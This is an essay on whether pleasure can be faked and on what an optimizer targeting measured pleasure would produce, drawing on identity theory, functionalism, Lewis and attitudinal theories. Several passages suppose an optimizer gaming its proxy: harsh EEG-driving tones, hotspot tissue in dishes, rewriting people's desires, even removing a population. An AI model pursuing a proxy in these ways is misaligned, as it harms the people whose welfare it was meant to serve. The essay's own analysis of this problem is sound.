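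Suppose the system can generate any sound. When a sound pulses steadily, EEG recordings tend to show activity at the same rate, and the chill interface's EEG model reads rhythms between 4 and 40 cycles per second. If a harsh tone throbbing at the right rate adds 60 points to the score without adding any enjoyment, it will outscore every song in the charts. The EEG model learned from six pieces of music per person, so its training doesn't show how it would respond to such a tone. This would be an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

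*Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions*, a critical review, describes a study of ten workers in which a generative model composed new melodies from the parts of songs that EEG had identified as preferred. Fluctuations in frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference between the two sides of the forehead used as a sign of emotion, increased by 53% with the new melodies. The workers' average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5, but the study had no comparison group to show whether ordinary songs would have done better. The melodies still resembled music the workers liked, so they probably stayed fairly close to the range in which the EEG is informative. If a model were rewarded directly for the fluctuations, nothing in that reward would keep its melodies within this range.

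Direct stimulation would widen the search much further. An implant could vary the site, strength and timing of its current to minimize fast activity in the amygdala. It might lower that activity more by disrupting the amygdala than by relieving the depression, or it might use settings that interfere with the recording. In both cases the marker would appear without the experience it is supposed to indicate. Asking the patient how she feels would probably reveal this, provided that her doctors trust her answer over the reading.

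Her answer would be less useful if the implant were set to increase a signal that really did follow pleasure. It might settle on a current that made her feel wonderful while she stared at a wall, and her ratings, her doctor's assessment and the recording would all indicate successful treatment.

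## If pleasure is a brain state, can it still be faked?

An implant that makes someone feel blissful in front of a blank wall does more than raise a reading on a measure of pleasure, because the person feels the bliss. Some philosophers explain this by saying that pleasure is a certain kind of brain activity, which the implant's current produces. If they are right, and if somebody knew which activity it was, an optimizer could aim directly at that activity and would never produce a marker of pleasure without the experience.

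This view is type identity theory, which holds that a kind of mental state is the same thing as a kind of brain state. Philosophers usually discuss pain, which they identify with "C-fibre firing". C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry signals of dull, aching pain, and most lie outside the brain, but the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minds and Machines* (2011) treat the phrase as a placeholder for a more realistic candidate. Similarly, N can stand for whatever kind of brain state the theory identifies with pleasure.

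In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) distinguishes this claim about kinds from a claim about single events, such as that Jones's pain at six o'clock was the firing of his C-fibres at that time. An optimizer needs the claim about kinds, because the claim that every pleasure is some brain event doesn't specify which event to produce.

### Lightning, tides and Bill Sikes

Place defended this kind of view in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956). He accepted that words for sensations and words for brain processes differ in meaning, since people can describe what they feel without knowing they have a brain. He compared the view to "His table is an old packing case". The table and the packing case are one object, but nobody could learn this from a dictionary. Similarly, a cloud is a mass of tiny droplets, although it looks fleecy from a distance and like fog from inside.

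Place also asked when two sets of observations are of the same thing. His test was whether one set, together with a scientific theory, explains the other. We identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because the theory of electric charges explains why someone looking at the sky sees a flash. Regular correlation is not enough, since the height of the tide follows the phases of the moon, but a record of tides is not a record of the moon's phases. On this test, N is pleasure only if N, together with a good theory of the brain, explains why people say they are enjoying themselves, why they smile and why they want more.

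No current measure comes close to explaining why people say they are enjoying something. The brain signature that Kragel and colleagues trained only helps to tell when they are enjoying it. Opioid activity in a hedonic hotspot in the brain does better, because it causes the reaction as well as accompanying it, but the reaction is a rat licking its lips rather than a person's report.

N could be pleasure even though nothing in it glows or feels warm. Place points out that people who report a green after-image mean they are having the kind of experience they normally have when they look at something green, not that there is a green object inside their heads. Likewise, a neuroscientist examining a warm glow of contentment need not find anything warm or glowing.

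Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, made the claim stricter: he meant identity in the sense in which 7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5. Researchers often say that a brain state "correlates with" a feeling, but Smart objects that this treats them as two things, because "You cannot correlate something with itself". For example, footprints can be correlated with burglars, but Bill Sikes, the burglar in *Oliver Twist*, cannot be correlated with himself.

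If pleasure is a brain state, N, then producing N always produces pleasure. But a smile, a rating or a scan can still be faked without N, just as anyone with a boot can make footprints in a flower bed when no burglar has been near the house. In the notation for interventions, P(pleasure given do(N)) is 1, whereas P(pleasure given do(a reading of N)) is the same as the probability of pleasure without the intervention.

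The second probability matters because an optimizer usually has only a reading to go by. Physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of motion of its molecules. Someone paid to keep a room warm could hold a match to the thermometer, which would raise the reading but leave the room cold. They could also burn the furniture, which would make the room warm, and that warmth would be real however it was produced. Similarly, if identity theory is true, N is real pleasure however it is produced, but a reading of N can still be triggered without N.

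Pleasure may be a harder case for identity theory than the examples its founders chose. Smart preferred to discuss after-images rather than pain because being in pain is partly being distressed, which he thought might be a matter of how a person is inclined to behave. Place likewise thought that a dispositional account of wanting was fundamentally sound. Pleasantness seems closer to distress and wanting than to an after-image, so someone could accept everything Place and Smart wrote about sensations and still doubt that the pleasantness of a sensation is a brain process.

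### Finding out what pleasure is

Suppose there is an N to find. Philosophers have mostly looked for what pleasures have in common by attending to their own. Some report that eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story share a positive buzz, while others find nothing in common. Broi argues in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure* that this method has reached its limit. People eating a strawberry cannot separate its smell from its taste, although both contribute to the flavour, and untrained listeners often cannot pick out the notes in a chord. Likewise, all pleasures could share an ingredient that no one can isolate by introspection.

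Broi proposes to investigate pleasure as a possible natural kind, a category that exists because of how the world is and not because of what interests us. Gold and helium are standard examples. The investigation starts with properties that tend to occur together and then looks for what explains them. For example, water is transparent and drinkable, and the discovery that it is H₂O explained why.

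Broi lists several such properties of pleasure. Pleasures are conscious, and there seems to be something it is like to have them. People want them to occur and to continue, judge them favourably, and remember this when deciding what to do next. Pleasures also seem to be good and to give people reasons to pursue them. Most philosophical theories treat one of these properties as the essence of pleasure, which makes the others hard to explain. On Broi's approach, one underlying mechanism, probably in the brain, might explain them all.

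On this view, a fake pleasure would have some of the properties on Broi's list without the mechanism that normally produces them, just as fool's gold is yellow and shiny but contains no gold atoms. The volunteers who worked for a dose of morphine they could not tell from a placebo had at least one of those properties, motivation. Nobody examined their brains, so we don't know whether they had the mechanism.

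The reverse case, in which the mechanism is active in somebody who feels nothing, is harder. This might still be pleasure, just as steam is still H₂O even though nobody can drink it. Broi leaves the question open because the answer depends on how far we are willing to revise the ordinary idea of pleasure, and on whether an unfelt pleasure could be good for anyone. The designer of a machine that targets the mechanism has to answer it, because if the mechanism can run without feeling, calling it pleasure would permit the machine to produce a great deal of something that nobody enjoys.

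One objection to Broi's approach is that it lets scientists define pleasure, and they might end up studying something else under the same name. Broi replies that scientists could take over the concept of water but not the concept of pleasure, because pleasure matters too much to ethics and people know too much about it from their own experience. This seems right about philosophers, but it is less reassuring about engineers, who would probably build whatever definition the scientists had into a machine.

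The investigation might also find more than one kind. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, argues that the word "pleasure" covers two systems, corresponding to "wanting" and "liking", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) allows that these two could replace our single everyday notion. In that case no single N would be pleasure. Broi suggests that philosophers might then have to stop talking of pleasure and look for neighbouring kinds instead, which would be awkward for hedonists and classical utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure.

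Katz, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, has suggested a more ambitious identity, in which the neural state, the experience and its value may be "not distinct in nature, but only conceptually different". He suggests this in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, in reply to philosophers who think that evolution gave us the belief that pleasure is good whether or not it is true, so that a simpler picture of the world would leave value out. If the three are one thing, leaving value out might not make the picture any simpler. Katz presents this identity as a possibility and does not try to prove it. If it is true, then producing N produces something good as well as something felt, though whether such an identity could settle the question of value is a separate dispute.

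Katz also suggests that people may have learned which state the word "pleasure" refers to partly through its outward displays, such as a genuine smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes. That would not make the smile part of pleasure, just as gold paint is not gold even though people learned to identify gold by its colour.

### Could N occur without pleasure?

Place and Smart thought that their identity claims were true but might have been false. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), Saul Kripke argued that such claims, if true, could not have been false, whether they concern pain or established examples such as heat. MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) gives the example of the singer Sting, who is Gordon Sumner. He might never have used either name, but he could not have been somebody other than himself. Kripke thinks that "heat", "water", "pain" and "C-fibre firing" work in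 the same way as names, each picking out the same thing in every possible situation. So if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could occur without the other.

But it seems easy to imagine pain without C-fibre firing. *Mind/Brain Identity Theories and Rigidity* (2018) uses the example of the world Bishop Berkeley believed in, which contains minds and ideas but no physical objects. People there could presumably be in pain without having any C-fibres. If such a world is possible, then pain is not C-fibre firing in our world either.

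The obvious reply is that people can also seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, although heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke explains that they are really imagining the *sensation* of heat, produced by something else. This explanation does not work for pain, because anyone who has the sensation of pain is in pain. The argument also applies to pleasure. If someone could be in N without feeling anything pleasant, they would be in N without pleasure, so N and pleasure would be different things.

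If Kripke is right, N is again only a marker of pleasure, though perhaps an extremely good one. His argument is about what is possible, and it gives no reason to think that anyone has ever actually been in N without enjoying it. A law of nature might connect N to pleasure so reliably that, in practice, producing N would always cause pleasure.

Philosophers have also questioned whether we can trust these imagined cases. Tyndal argues that we have no good reason to accept that a world with pain but no C-fibre firing, or C-fibre firing but no pain, is plausible, and that misleading intuitions and experiences probably explain why people accept it. Broi argues, for a different purpose, that introspection shows us what our experience is like but not what it could have been. So someone who attends closely to a pleasure and notices no neurons has not learned that the pleasure could exist without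 them.

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Joseph Levine argues that Kripke's intuition reveals a gap in what we can explain, but does not show that materialism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Once we know what H₂O is, we can see why it boils and freezes as water does. Even if pleasure is N, knowing everything about N might not tell us why N feels good, or why it feels like anything. Someone designing an optimizer therefore could not check that pleasure is N by studying N more closely. They would have to keep asking people in N how they feel.

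Kripke's claim that identities are necessary also affects how we can test whether N is pleasure. One person who was in N and felt no pleasure would be enough to show that N is not pleasure, though the two could still be correlated. The most informative cases are therefore unusual ones, such as people under anaesthetic, but these people cannot say what they feel.

### Octopuses, madmen and Martians

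In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different difficulty. An octopus can presumably feel pain, but its nervous system evolved separately from ours for over 500 million years and is built very differently. If pain is one particular brain state, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of exactly that state, which Putnam thought very unlikely. The alternative, called multiple realization, is that different physical states can be the same mental state in different creatures.

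If pleasure were a state of the human ventral pallidum, an octopus could not have any, however much it seemed to enjoy a crab. An optimizer that accepted this identity would give octopuses no weight. The objection is weaker for animals more closely related to us, since Sizer describes similar reward pathways across mammals and in reptiles. An identity theorist can use this similarity to argue that N is a broad kind of state that many species share. They can also say that pleasure is N in humans and something else in octopuses, and look for a separate identity for each species.

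Putnam preferred functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects in the whole system. Pleasure might be the state that food, company and success typically cause, and that typically leads to smiling, wanting more and saying that one is enjoying oneself. According to role functionalism, one version of this view, to feel pleasure is just to be in some state that plays this role, and a state of silicon could play it as well as a state of neurons.

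This gets the octopus right but opens a new loophole. An optimizer would look for the system that fits the description using the fewest resources. If the description is as short as the one above, a small program with a reward number, a few inputs and a speech synthesizer might meet it, which would be something like the tiny reward centres that Yudkowsky worried about. A longer description, covering memory, attention and mood, would make the resulting system more like a person, but nobody knows how long it would have to be to close the loophole.

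David Lewis wanted to allow that an octopus can feel pain while still holding that human pain is a brain state. On his view, we use a causal role to pick out a state, and the pleasure or pain is the state that occupies that role. In humans, this is a neural state. Lewis (1993) says in *Reduction of Mind* that the mental state is only contingently identical to the neural one, because a different state could have occupied the role. He therefore answers Kripke by denying that "pain" picks out the same thing in every possible situation.

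Closer To Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory* describes two characters Lewis invented to test the idea. A Martian has hydraulics instead of neurons, and feels pain when cavities in his feet inflate. He hates it and tries to stop it, as we would. A madman has the neural state that is pain in other humans, but in him exercise causes it, it makes him concentrate, and he has no wish to avoid it. Lewis thinks both are in pain, because the Martian is in the state that plays the role of pain among Martians, and the madman is in the state that plays it among humans.

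There could also be mad pleasure. A woman might go into the state that is pleasure in other people each time she stubs her toe, but respond by doing her accounts, without smiling or wanting to stub it again. According to role functionalism, she feels no pleasure because nothing in her plays the role of pleasure, whereas on Lewis's view she does feel it.

Whether someone is in pain then depends on which population they belong to. Lewis's four criteria are that the population should be ours, that the person should belong to it, that the person should not be exceptional in it, and that it should be a natural kind such as a species. In *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), Eric Schwitzgebel points out that all four are facts about how someone is related to others, although we might expect pain to depend only on what is going on inside them. Suppose that a state plays the role of pain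 in most people but the role of hunger in one man and a few others. On Lewis's view, the man is in pain when he is in that state. If somebody killed the majority, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would apparently become hunger without any change inside him.

An optimizer could exploit this. Suppose a state that is very easy to produce plays the role of pleasure in one person in a thousand and the role of boredom in everyone else. On Lewis's view, that one person is bored in that state, like all the others. But if a machine removed the other 999, the same state would count as pleasure in her, though nothing in her had changed. This seems a good reason to think that something is wrong with the theory, or at least with any plan to give it to a machine.

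### The rook and the rest of the board

In chess, a rook gives check when it is on the same row or column as the enemy king with nothing between them. A player asked what is giving check will point to the rook, but the same rook on the same square of an otherwise empty board would not be giving check.

In 1981 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made this kind of distinction for mental states. A state's core realizer is the specific activity that comes and goes with it, like the rook. Its total realizer is that activity plus everything else the state needs to exist, like the rook, the king and the empty squares between them. Only the total realizer guarantees the state. David Chalmers similarly separates core from total neural correlates of consciousness. Under his definition, the brain activity only has to be enough for the experience under certain conditions, such as in a brain that is working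 normally.

Most experiments are good at finding the core and bad at finding the rest. Researchers look for what is special about pleasure by comparing people who are enjoying a drink with people who are having a neutral one. Both groups are awake, have working brainstems, and can taste and remember, so these shared features largely cancel out in the comparison. If being awake is necessary for pleasure, this method will hardly ever show it, because nobody in either group is asleep.

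Telling an optimizer to produce what the experiment found asks only for the core brain activity, not for the background conditions that may be needed for pleasure. Because those conditions cost money, the optimizer will look for the cheapest way to supply the core alone. A rat's brain weighs about two grams, which is roughly 2,000 cubic millimetres, and the hotspot that Peciña and Berridge mapped is about one cubic millimetre. If the optimizer can keep pieces of tissue alive in a dish and stimulate them with an opioid drug, it can have some 2,000 active hotspots for each whole brain it gives up. If feeling anything requires a whole brain, it will have replaced an animal that could enjoy sugar with tissue that feels nothing.

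Neuroscientists already keep slices of the accumbens alive for hours and record how their cells respond to such drugs. Few if any people think the slices feel pleasure, but anyone who identifies pleasure with the cells' activity has to explain why the slices don't.

### Five theories and five interventions

The table shows whether an intervention produces pleasure under the two forms of identity theory, role functionalism, Lewis's view and a form of dualism. In this form of dualism, experiences are not physical, but laws of nature connect them to brain states, so a given brain state always brings the same experience.

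| Theory | A forced smile | A BOLD pattern made by altering blood flow | A hotspot stimulated in an awake person | The same under anaesthetic or in isolated tissue | A whole brain state reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity with a small subcortical state | No | No | Yes, if the hotspot's activity is that state | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Identity with a widespread state | No | No | Only if the stimulation sets off the rest | No | Yes |
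| Role functionalism | No | No | Only if it has pleasure's usual effects | No | Yes, in a brain that goes on working |
| Lewis's realizer view | No | No | Yes, if this state normally plays the role in humans | Person: yes, on the same condition. Tissue: unclear | Yes, in a human |
| Dualism with psychophysical laws | No | No | Depends on the laws, probably yes | Depends on the laws | Yes |

Forcing a smile does not produce pleasure on any of these views. Facial muscles are not part of either brain state, or of the state that plays the role of pleasure on Lewis's view. Role functionalism comes closest to counting a forced smile as pleasure, because smiling is one of the usual effects of pleasure. However, the theory requires an inner state that causes the smile along with the other effects, and here an electrode or a paralysing drug causes it. A dualist could in principle believe in a law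 that connects smiles to delight, but people can hold a smile for a photograph without feeling delight, which is evidence against such a law.

For the second column, imagine a drug that opens blood vessels in just the right places to give the scan a perfect score for pleasure, while leaving the neurons' activity unchanged. The theory that pleasure is a widespread brain state is the most likely to mislead here, since the score also comes from the whole brain. But N is the activity of the neurons and the scan measures blood, so the drug changes the score without changing N. For the functionalist and for Lewis, the change in blood flow isn't pleasure because, without a change in the neurons, it leads to no wanting, reports or smiles. Dualists again have to rely on evidence, which here is that breathing extra carbon dioxide raises the signal across much of the brain without making people joyful.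 If the extra blood did alter the neurons, the intervention would belong in a later column.

The theories begin to differ in the case of the awake person. If pleasure is the hotspot's activity, stimulating the hotspot is enough to cause it. But in rats, the opioid drug produced no "liking" reactions until they tasted sugar. A defender of the small state can answer that the rats felt pleasure without showing it, which would be hard to test. Or they can answer that N is a particular kind of hotspot activity that needs a signal from the tongue. The second answer is more believable, but it makes the small state larger. The encyclopedia entry describes neurons that can work in several modes and join different circuits, some of which make the difference between feeling happy and feeling sad. If so, knowing where the activity occurs is not enough to identify the state.

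If pleasure is a widespread brain state, activity in the hotspot can help trigger it, but whether pleasure occurs depends on the rest of the brain. Role functionalism allows a state to have an unusual cause on one occasion, so activity caused by an electrode can count as pleasure if it makes the person want it to continue and say that it feels good. On Lewis's view, the activity can be pleasure even without those effects, provided that the same state normally plays pleasure's role in other people. The dualist answers "probably yes" because a few patients report pleasure when doctors stimulate deep parts of their brains, which suggests that some law connects activity there, or activity that it sets off, to the feeling.

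The fourth column is hardest for defenders of the small state, who have to answer yes. If pleasure is that activity, then a person lying unconscious on an operating table is enjoying herself whenever it occurs, and so is a slice of brain tissue in a dish. One could accept this, but it is far more natural to conclude that the activity was only the core of something larger. A widespread state avoids the problem, because anaesthetics disrupt communication across the brain and a slice has no other areas to communicate with. The answer is also no under role functionalism, because activity that can't lead to a wish, a memory or a report isn't playing the role.

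Lewis's view gives the oddest result. An anaesthetized woman is human, so if hotspot activity normally plays the role of pleasure in humans, she has mad pleasure, which is still pleasure though it has lost its usual effects. The slice is harder to judge, because it isn't clear that a slice belongs to any population. Lewis could avoid both problems by saying that the total realizer, not the core realizer, occupies the role. His answers would then match those for a widespread state. Dualism itself doesn't settle either case. A law might attach feeling to the activity wherever it occurs, or only inside a waking brain, and the slice gives no evidence about which law holds.

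Smart thought we should not believe in such laws. He expected the basic laws of nature to concern simple things such as particles, whereas these laws would have to connect a sensation to an arrangement of billions of neurons. He admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith". Dualists can answer that the existence of feeling is a basic fact that the physics of simple things leaves out. The dispute hardly affects what an optimizer should do, because if the laws hold, producing the right brain state brings pleasure just as surely as it would if the state were pleasure.

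This is why all five theories give the same answer in the last column. Somebody who reproduces everything a brain does during an hour of happiness has reproduced the small state, the widespread state and whatever occupies the role, and has met the conditions of any psychophysical law. Role functionalism also requires the copy to keep running long enough to have effects. Copying everything is the safest way to avoid producing a marker without the experience, and by far the most difficult. It doesn't ensure that the pleasure has its proper object, because a perfect copy of the grandmother's amusement would still be amusement even if nobody had told a joke.

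### When the identity is wrong

In the 1980s, a scientist asked to identify N would probably have answered dopamine. That answer fitted the presence of similar circuits throughout the animal kingdom. But Sizer points out that dopamine activity rises before an animal gets what it is after and drops just before it reaches the goal, which is the wrong time for a signal of enjoyment.

Scientists could abandon the dopamine theory of pleasure because they had never treated dopamine as pleasure by definition. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant pathways still licked their lips at sugar. This was evidence against the theory for anyone who took dopamine activity to be a sign of pleasure, or who hypothesized that the two were identical. If pleasure simply *meant* dopamine activity, the same rats would have shown only that animals can lick their lips without pleasure, and no experiment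 could have revealed the error.

A machine with a fixed target is in that position permanently. Suppose that someone in 1985 had defined pleasure as dopamine activity, made that the machine's goal, and asked an auditor to check whether the machine ever produced the marker without the experience. The auditor would have reported that this was impossible, because the definition made the two identical. Meanwhile, the machine might have started breeding roundworms to produce more dopamine activity. Sizer notes that the species *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has around 300 neurons, has its own dopamine circuit.

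Having the machine account for the designer's doubts does not help much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a budget can buy either 10,000 hours of pleasure through dinners, which certainly work, or a million hours of N in isolated tissue. If the designer thinks it 90% likely that N is pleasure, the tissue is worth an expected 900,000 hours, and the machine chooses it. At 50% the tissue is worth 500,000 hours, and at 2% it is still worth 20,000. The machine chooses dinners only if the designer thinks it less than 1% likely that N is pleasure. If it chooses the tissue and N is not pleasure, nobody gets any pleasure, but the display still shows a million hours.

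## Does a pleasure need an object?

An exact copy of the grandmother's amusement would feel the same to her whether or not anyone had told a joke. To decide whether the copy lacks anything, we need to know what it means for a pleasure to be about something, and whether a pleasure can be about nothing.

### What it is to enjoy something

A pleasure can relate to its object in more than one way. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, distinguishes having a pleasant sensation, as in a massage, from being pleased that something is so and from enjoying something. A man on a train can be pleased that he will soon be home, perhaps without any pleasant sensation, but he can't enjoy being home until he gets there. Katz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a similar difference noticed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A person could enjoy a ride with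 someone without enjoying the thought that they are riding with them, or enjoy the thought without enjoying the ride.

Aristotle argues in the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that each activity has its own pleasure, which strengthens that activity. People who enjoy geometry become better at it. Pleasures from other sources weaken the activity. Someone who loves the flute can't follow an argument while a flute is playing nearby, and people in a theatre eat most of their sweets when the acting is bad. If an electrode gave a flautist pleasure unrelated to her playing, Aristotle would presumably expect her to play worse.

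In *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), Anthony Kenny used the medieval idea of a formal object to explain what emotions are about. The formal object of an act is what a thing must be for anyone to do that act to it. Only something wet can be dried, so the formal object of drying is something wet. For an emotion, the person must believe that the thing meets the condition. People fear what they take to be dangerous, and a man can envy the owner of some fruit trees only if he thinks the trees belong to someone else. He could even envy the owner of his own trees if he believed they stood on his neighbour's land.

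The formal object of amusement is something funny. The particular object of the grandmother's amusement is her grandson's joke, which is a proper object because it is funny. Her amusement could go wrong by having no particular object, or by having one that isn't funny. If pleasure in general has a formal object, it must be much less specific, perhaps just something that seems good.

### Four ways to lose the object

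A patient on morphine may feel a warm glow that isn't about anything. Someone who feels pleasure from an electrode may attribute it to whatever is in front of them, which gives it an invented object. People may also be pleased by something that isn't true. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, meaning that he had found how to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. This is impossible with ruler and compass, but believing he had done it presumably pleased him a great deal.

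In the remaining case, the object is real and deserves the pleasure but has no part in producing it. For example, a woman might attend a concert of music she would ordinarily love, with an implant set to delight her at eight o'clock whatever the orchestra plays. One could test whether the implant has bypassed the music by having the orchestra play badly. If her delight stays the same, the music was contributing nothing to it. If an antidepressant had instead restored her ability to enjoy music, her pleasure would again depend on how well the orchestra played.

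| Case | Does the pleasure seem to be about something? | Is that thing as the person takes it to be? | Did it cause the pleasure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amusement at a joke | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No object | No | – | – |
| Invented object | Yes | No | No |
| False belief | Yes | No | No, the belief did |
| Real object, bypassed | Yes | Yes | No |

These cases also differ in what happens when the person learns the truth. The parent who is proud of a daughter on a distant voyage would be heartbroken to hear that her ship had been destroyed. Hobbes would have lost his pleasure if he had accepted the mathematician John Wallis's refutation, though he never did. But the woman at the concert could learn how her implant works during the interval and be just as delighted in the second half. An optimizer therefore has to keep people deceived if it relies on false beliefs, but not if it relies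 on electrodes.

### A patient who found the surgeons funny

The best-known example of an apparently invented object comes from a short report that Itzhak Fried and colleagues published in *Nature* in 1998. While looking for the source of a 16-year-old girl's epileptic seizures, Fried found that she laughed whenever he stimulated a certain part of her left frontal lobe, an area less than an inch square according to Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor*. When he asked why she was laughing, she gave a different explanation each time, always involving something present. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, whatever she was looking at seemed hilarious, and she told the doctors, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

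The current may have produced a general merriment that she then connected with whatever she could see, as The Independent explains it. In that case, her amusement had no object until she supplied one. But the current may instead have changed how things looked to her. If the surgeons looked funny to her, she was laughing at them, and her amusement had an object that met Kenny's condition in her eyes, although there was nothing funny about them.

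A later patient's answers give some support to the idea that the merriment comes first. *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation* (Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman with epilepsy who laughed when doctors stimulated a point in her left frontal lobe, next to an area involved in speech. This happened six times over two days, and she didn't know they were using the same electrode each time. She made remarks such as "that was really funny", but when the doctors asked what was funny, she couldn't say. She felt "as if somebody was joking with me about something". She seems to have felt that something was funny without finding any particular thing funny. Her laughter sometimes made the doctors and technicians laugh too, which may then have given her something to laugh at.

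These are only two patients, with electrodes in different places, and their doctors may have questioned them differently. A teenager may also be more willing than a woman of 55 to tell her surgeons that they look ridiculous. Still, people seem to attribute pleasure to the wrong thing outside hospitals as well. Katz thinks that in experiments with hidden smiling faces, the brain attributed the pleasant reaction to the next thing available, which was the drink.

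Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce laughter or a smile without mirth. Fernández-Baca Vaca and colleagues review several such cases, including one in the cingulate cortex on the right side. *Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation* describes two stimulations of the cingulum, a bundle of nerve fibres. Stimulation on the right side produced laughter without mirth, while stimulation towards the front on the left produced laughter with positive emotion. So the position of the electrode can determine whether stimulation produces only a marker of pleasure or also a pleasant experience that lacks its proper object.

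In another patient, stimulation caused laughter followed by calm and happiness. Technology Networks' *Laughter is the Best Medicine for Brain Surgery* reports that doctors at Emory University used this effect two days later to help her through awake brain surgery. Her calm was not a normal response to such an operation, and it may be closer to a pleasure without an object than the other patients' amusement was.

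### Feelings and attitudes

Nobody seriously doubts that Fried's patient was amused. Whether her pleasure needed something to be about depends on what makes an experience a pleasure.

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore held that pleasure is one distinctive feeling, and *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2013) defends the same idea. Roger Crisp and Aaron Smuts think that pleasures are alike in feeling good, which need not be a separate ingredient in each of them. Crisp compares this to colour. Red and green things are all coloured, but nobody can find a red thing's colour apart from its redness.

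According to attitudinal theories, an experience is a pleasure because of the attitude its subject takes towards it or towards something else. Feldman thinks that pleasure is an attitude like belief, and that no feeling is essential to it. People can take this attitude towards many things, including things that aren't real, so Hobbes's pleasure in his supposed proof had an object even though there was no proof.

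Heathwood's theory covers only sensory pleasure. On this theory, a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants that very sensation for its own sake while having it. The person has to want it for its own sake because someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful. The desire has to be present during the sensation because someone might long for the taste of a cereal they loved as a child and then find it horribly sweet. It also has to be a desire for the very sensation they are having, because someone could wish they were smelling roses without realizing that they already were.

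Heathwood's theory therefore requires every sensory pleasure to have an object, but the object is only the sensation itself. If a patient wants her morphine glow for its own sake while she is feeling it, her pleasure has an object, even if that pleasure has nothing to do with the rest of her life. An attitudinal theory thus gives less support than one might expect to the objection that pleasures caused by an electrode aren't about anything.

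Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, accepts part of each view. He thinks pleasantness is felt, but as a modification of a sensation rather than a sensation itself. It can't occur without a sensation, just as a limp can't occur without walking. The sensation usually has an object. The taste of watermelon, for example, is a response to watermelon, so its pleasantness makes a person want more of the fruit as well as more of the taste. This account fits the finding that an opioid drug in the rats' hedonic hotspots didn't produce "liking" reactions until the rats tasted sugar. It doesn't explain why the drug didn't make some other sensation pleasant, such as the feel of the floor.

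Aydede's main objection to attitudinal theories is that they make pleasure too sophisticated. A baby enjoying milk would need an attitude towards its own sensation, which means being able to represent that sensation as well as the milk. Heathwood argues that rats clearly have desires, since we explain why a rat ran into a trap by saying that it wanted the cheese. But wanting cheese is different from wanting one's sensation of cheese, so this example doesn't answer Aydede's objection.

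### What the electrode has to produce

If pleasure is a feeling, all four cases in which the object is missing are cases of pleasure, and the pleasure itself is complete. The object may still matter for another reason. Pallies (2025), for example, argues that whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for them, in addition to the pleasure being good.

An attitudinal theory makes it harder to know whether an implant has caused pleasure. Suppose an implant gives 100 people the sensations of a massage. Sixty of them want those sensations for their own sake, and 40 find them irritating, much as Heathwood loves the burn of a vindaloo that his mother finds painful. An optimizer that measures massage sensations would count 100 pleasures, but on Heathwood's theory there are only 60. For the other 40 people, the implant triggers the measure of pleasure without causing pleasure, even artificially.

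The optimizer could add a second current that makes those 40 people want the sensation. By Heathwood's definition, there would then be 100 pleasures, because the definition doesn't restrict where a desire comes from. The original complaint would apply again, since everyone would be enjoying a tingle that an implant had produced, and for 40 of them the implant would also have produced the desire.

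An optimizer that can change desires doesn't need to simulate a massage. Everyone already has plenty of sensations, such as the pressure of the chair they are sitting on. If it is easier to change what people want than what they feel, the optimizer will make them want that pressure.

Whether a sensation counts as a pleasure on a desire theory depends on the kind of wanting the theory requires. If wanting the sensation to continue were enough, then B-19, who pressed his button thousands of times, would have been enjoying himself by definition. Katz gives the example of scratching an itch, which people can intensely want to continue, and do continue, without enjoying it. Heathwood later limited his theory to desires that involve genuine attraction, which would exclude such cravings. Katz suspects that restrictions like this build pleasure into the desire, in which case desire no longer explains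 what pleasure is.

### Bob and his twin

Attitudinal theorists must also decide whether the attitude always comes with its own feeling. Pallies and Dietz (2023) argue in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure* that either answer causes problems for these theories.

Suppose a pleasure doesn't need an object. Bob has a dreadful day. He has painful haemorrhoids, loses his job, walks home in freezing rain, breaks a toe, is left by his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same, including the self-reproach, but his attitudes are the opposite of Bob's. If the attitude is just a readiness to prolong or end a situation, Twin Bob is ready to prolong everything that Bob is ready to end, and this kind of theory implies that he has had a wonderful day. Pallies and Dietz can't make sense of that, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

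An attitudinal theorist might reply that two people can taste the same beer while only one of them enjoys it. But the one who dislikes it may also feel disgust, so their overall experiences may differ even if the taste doesn't. Bob and his twin don't differ in this way, because every part of their experience is the same.

Twin Bob is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give such a theory to a machine. An optimizer could make every miserable day count as pleasant by reversing people's attitudes while leaving every ache and humiliation as it was. People's behavior wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would try to make the day last longer.

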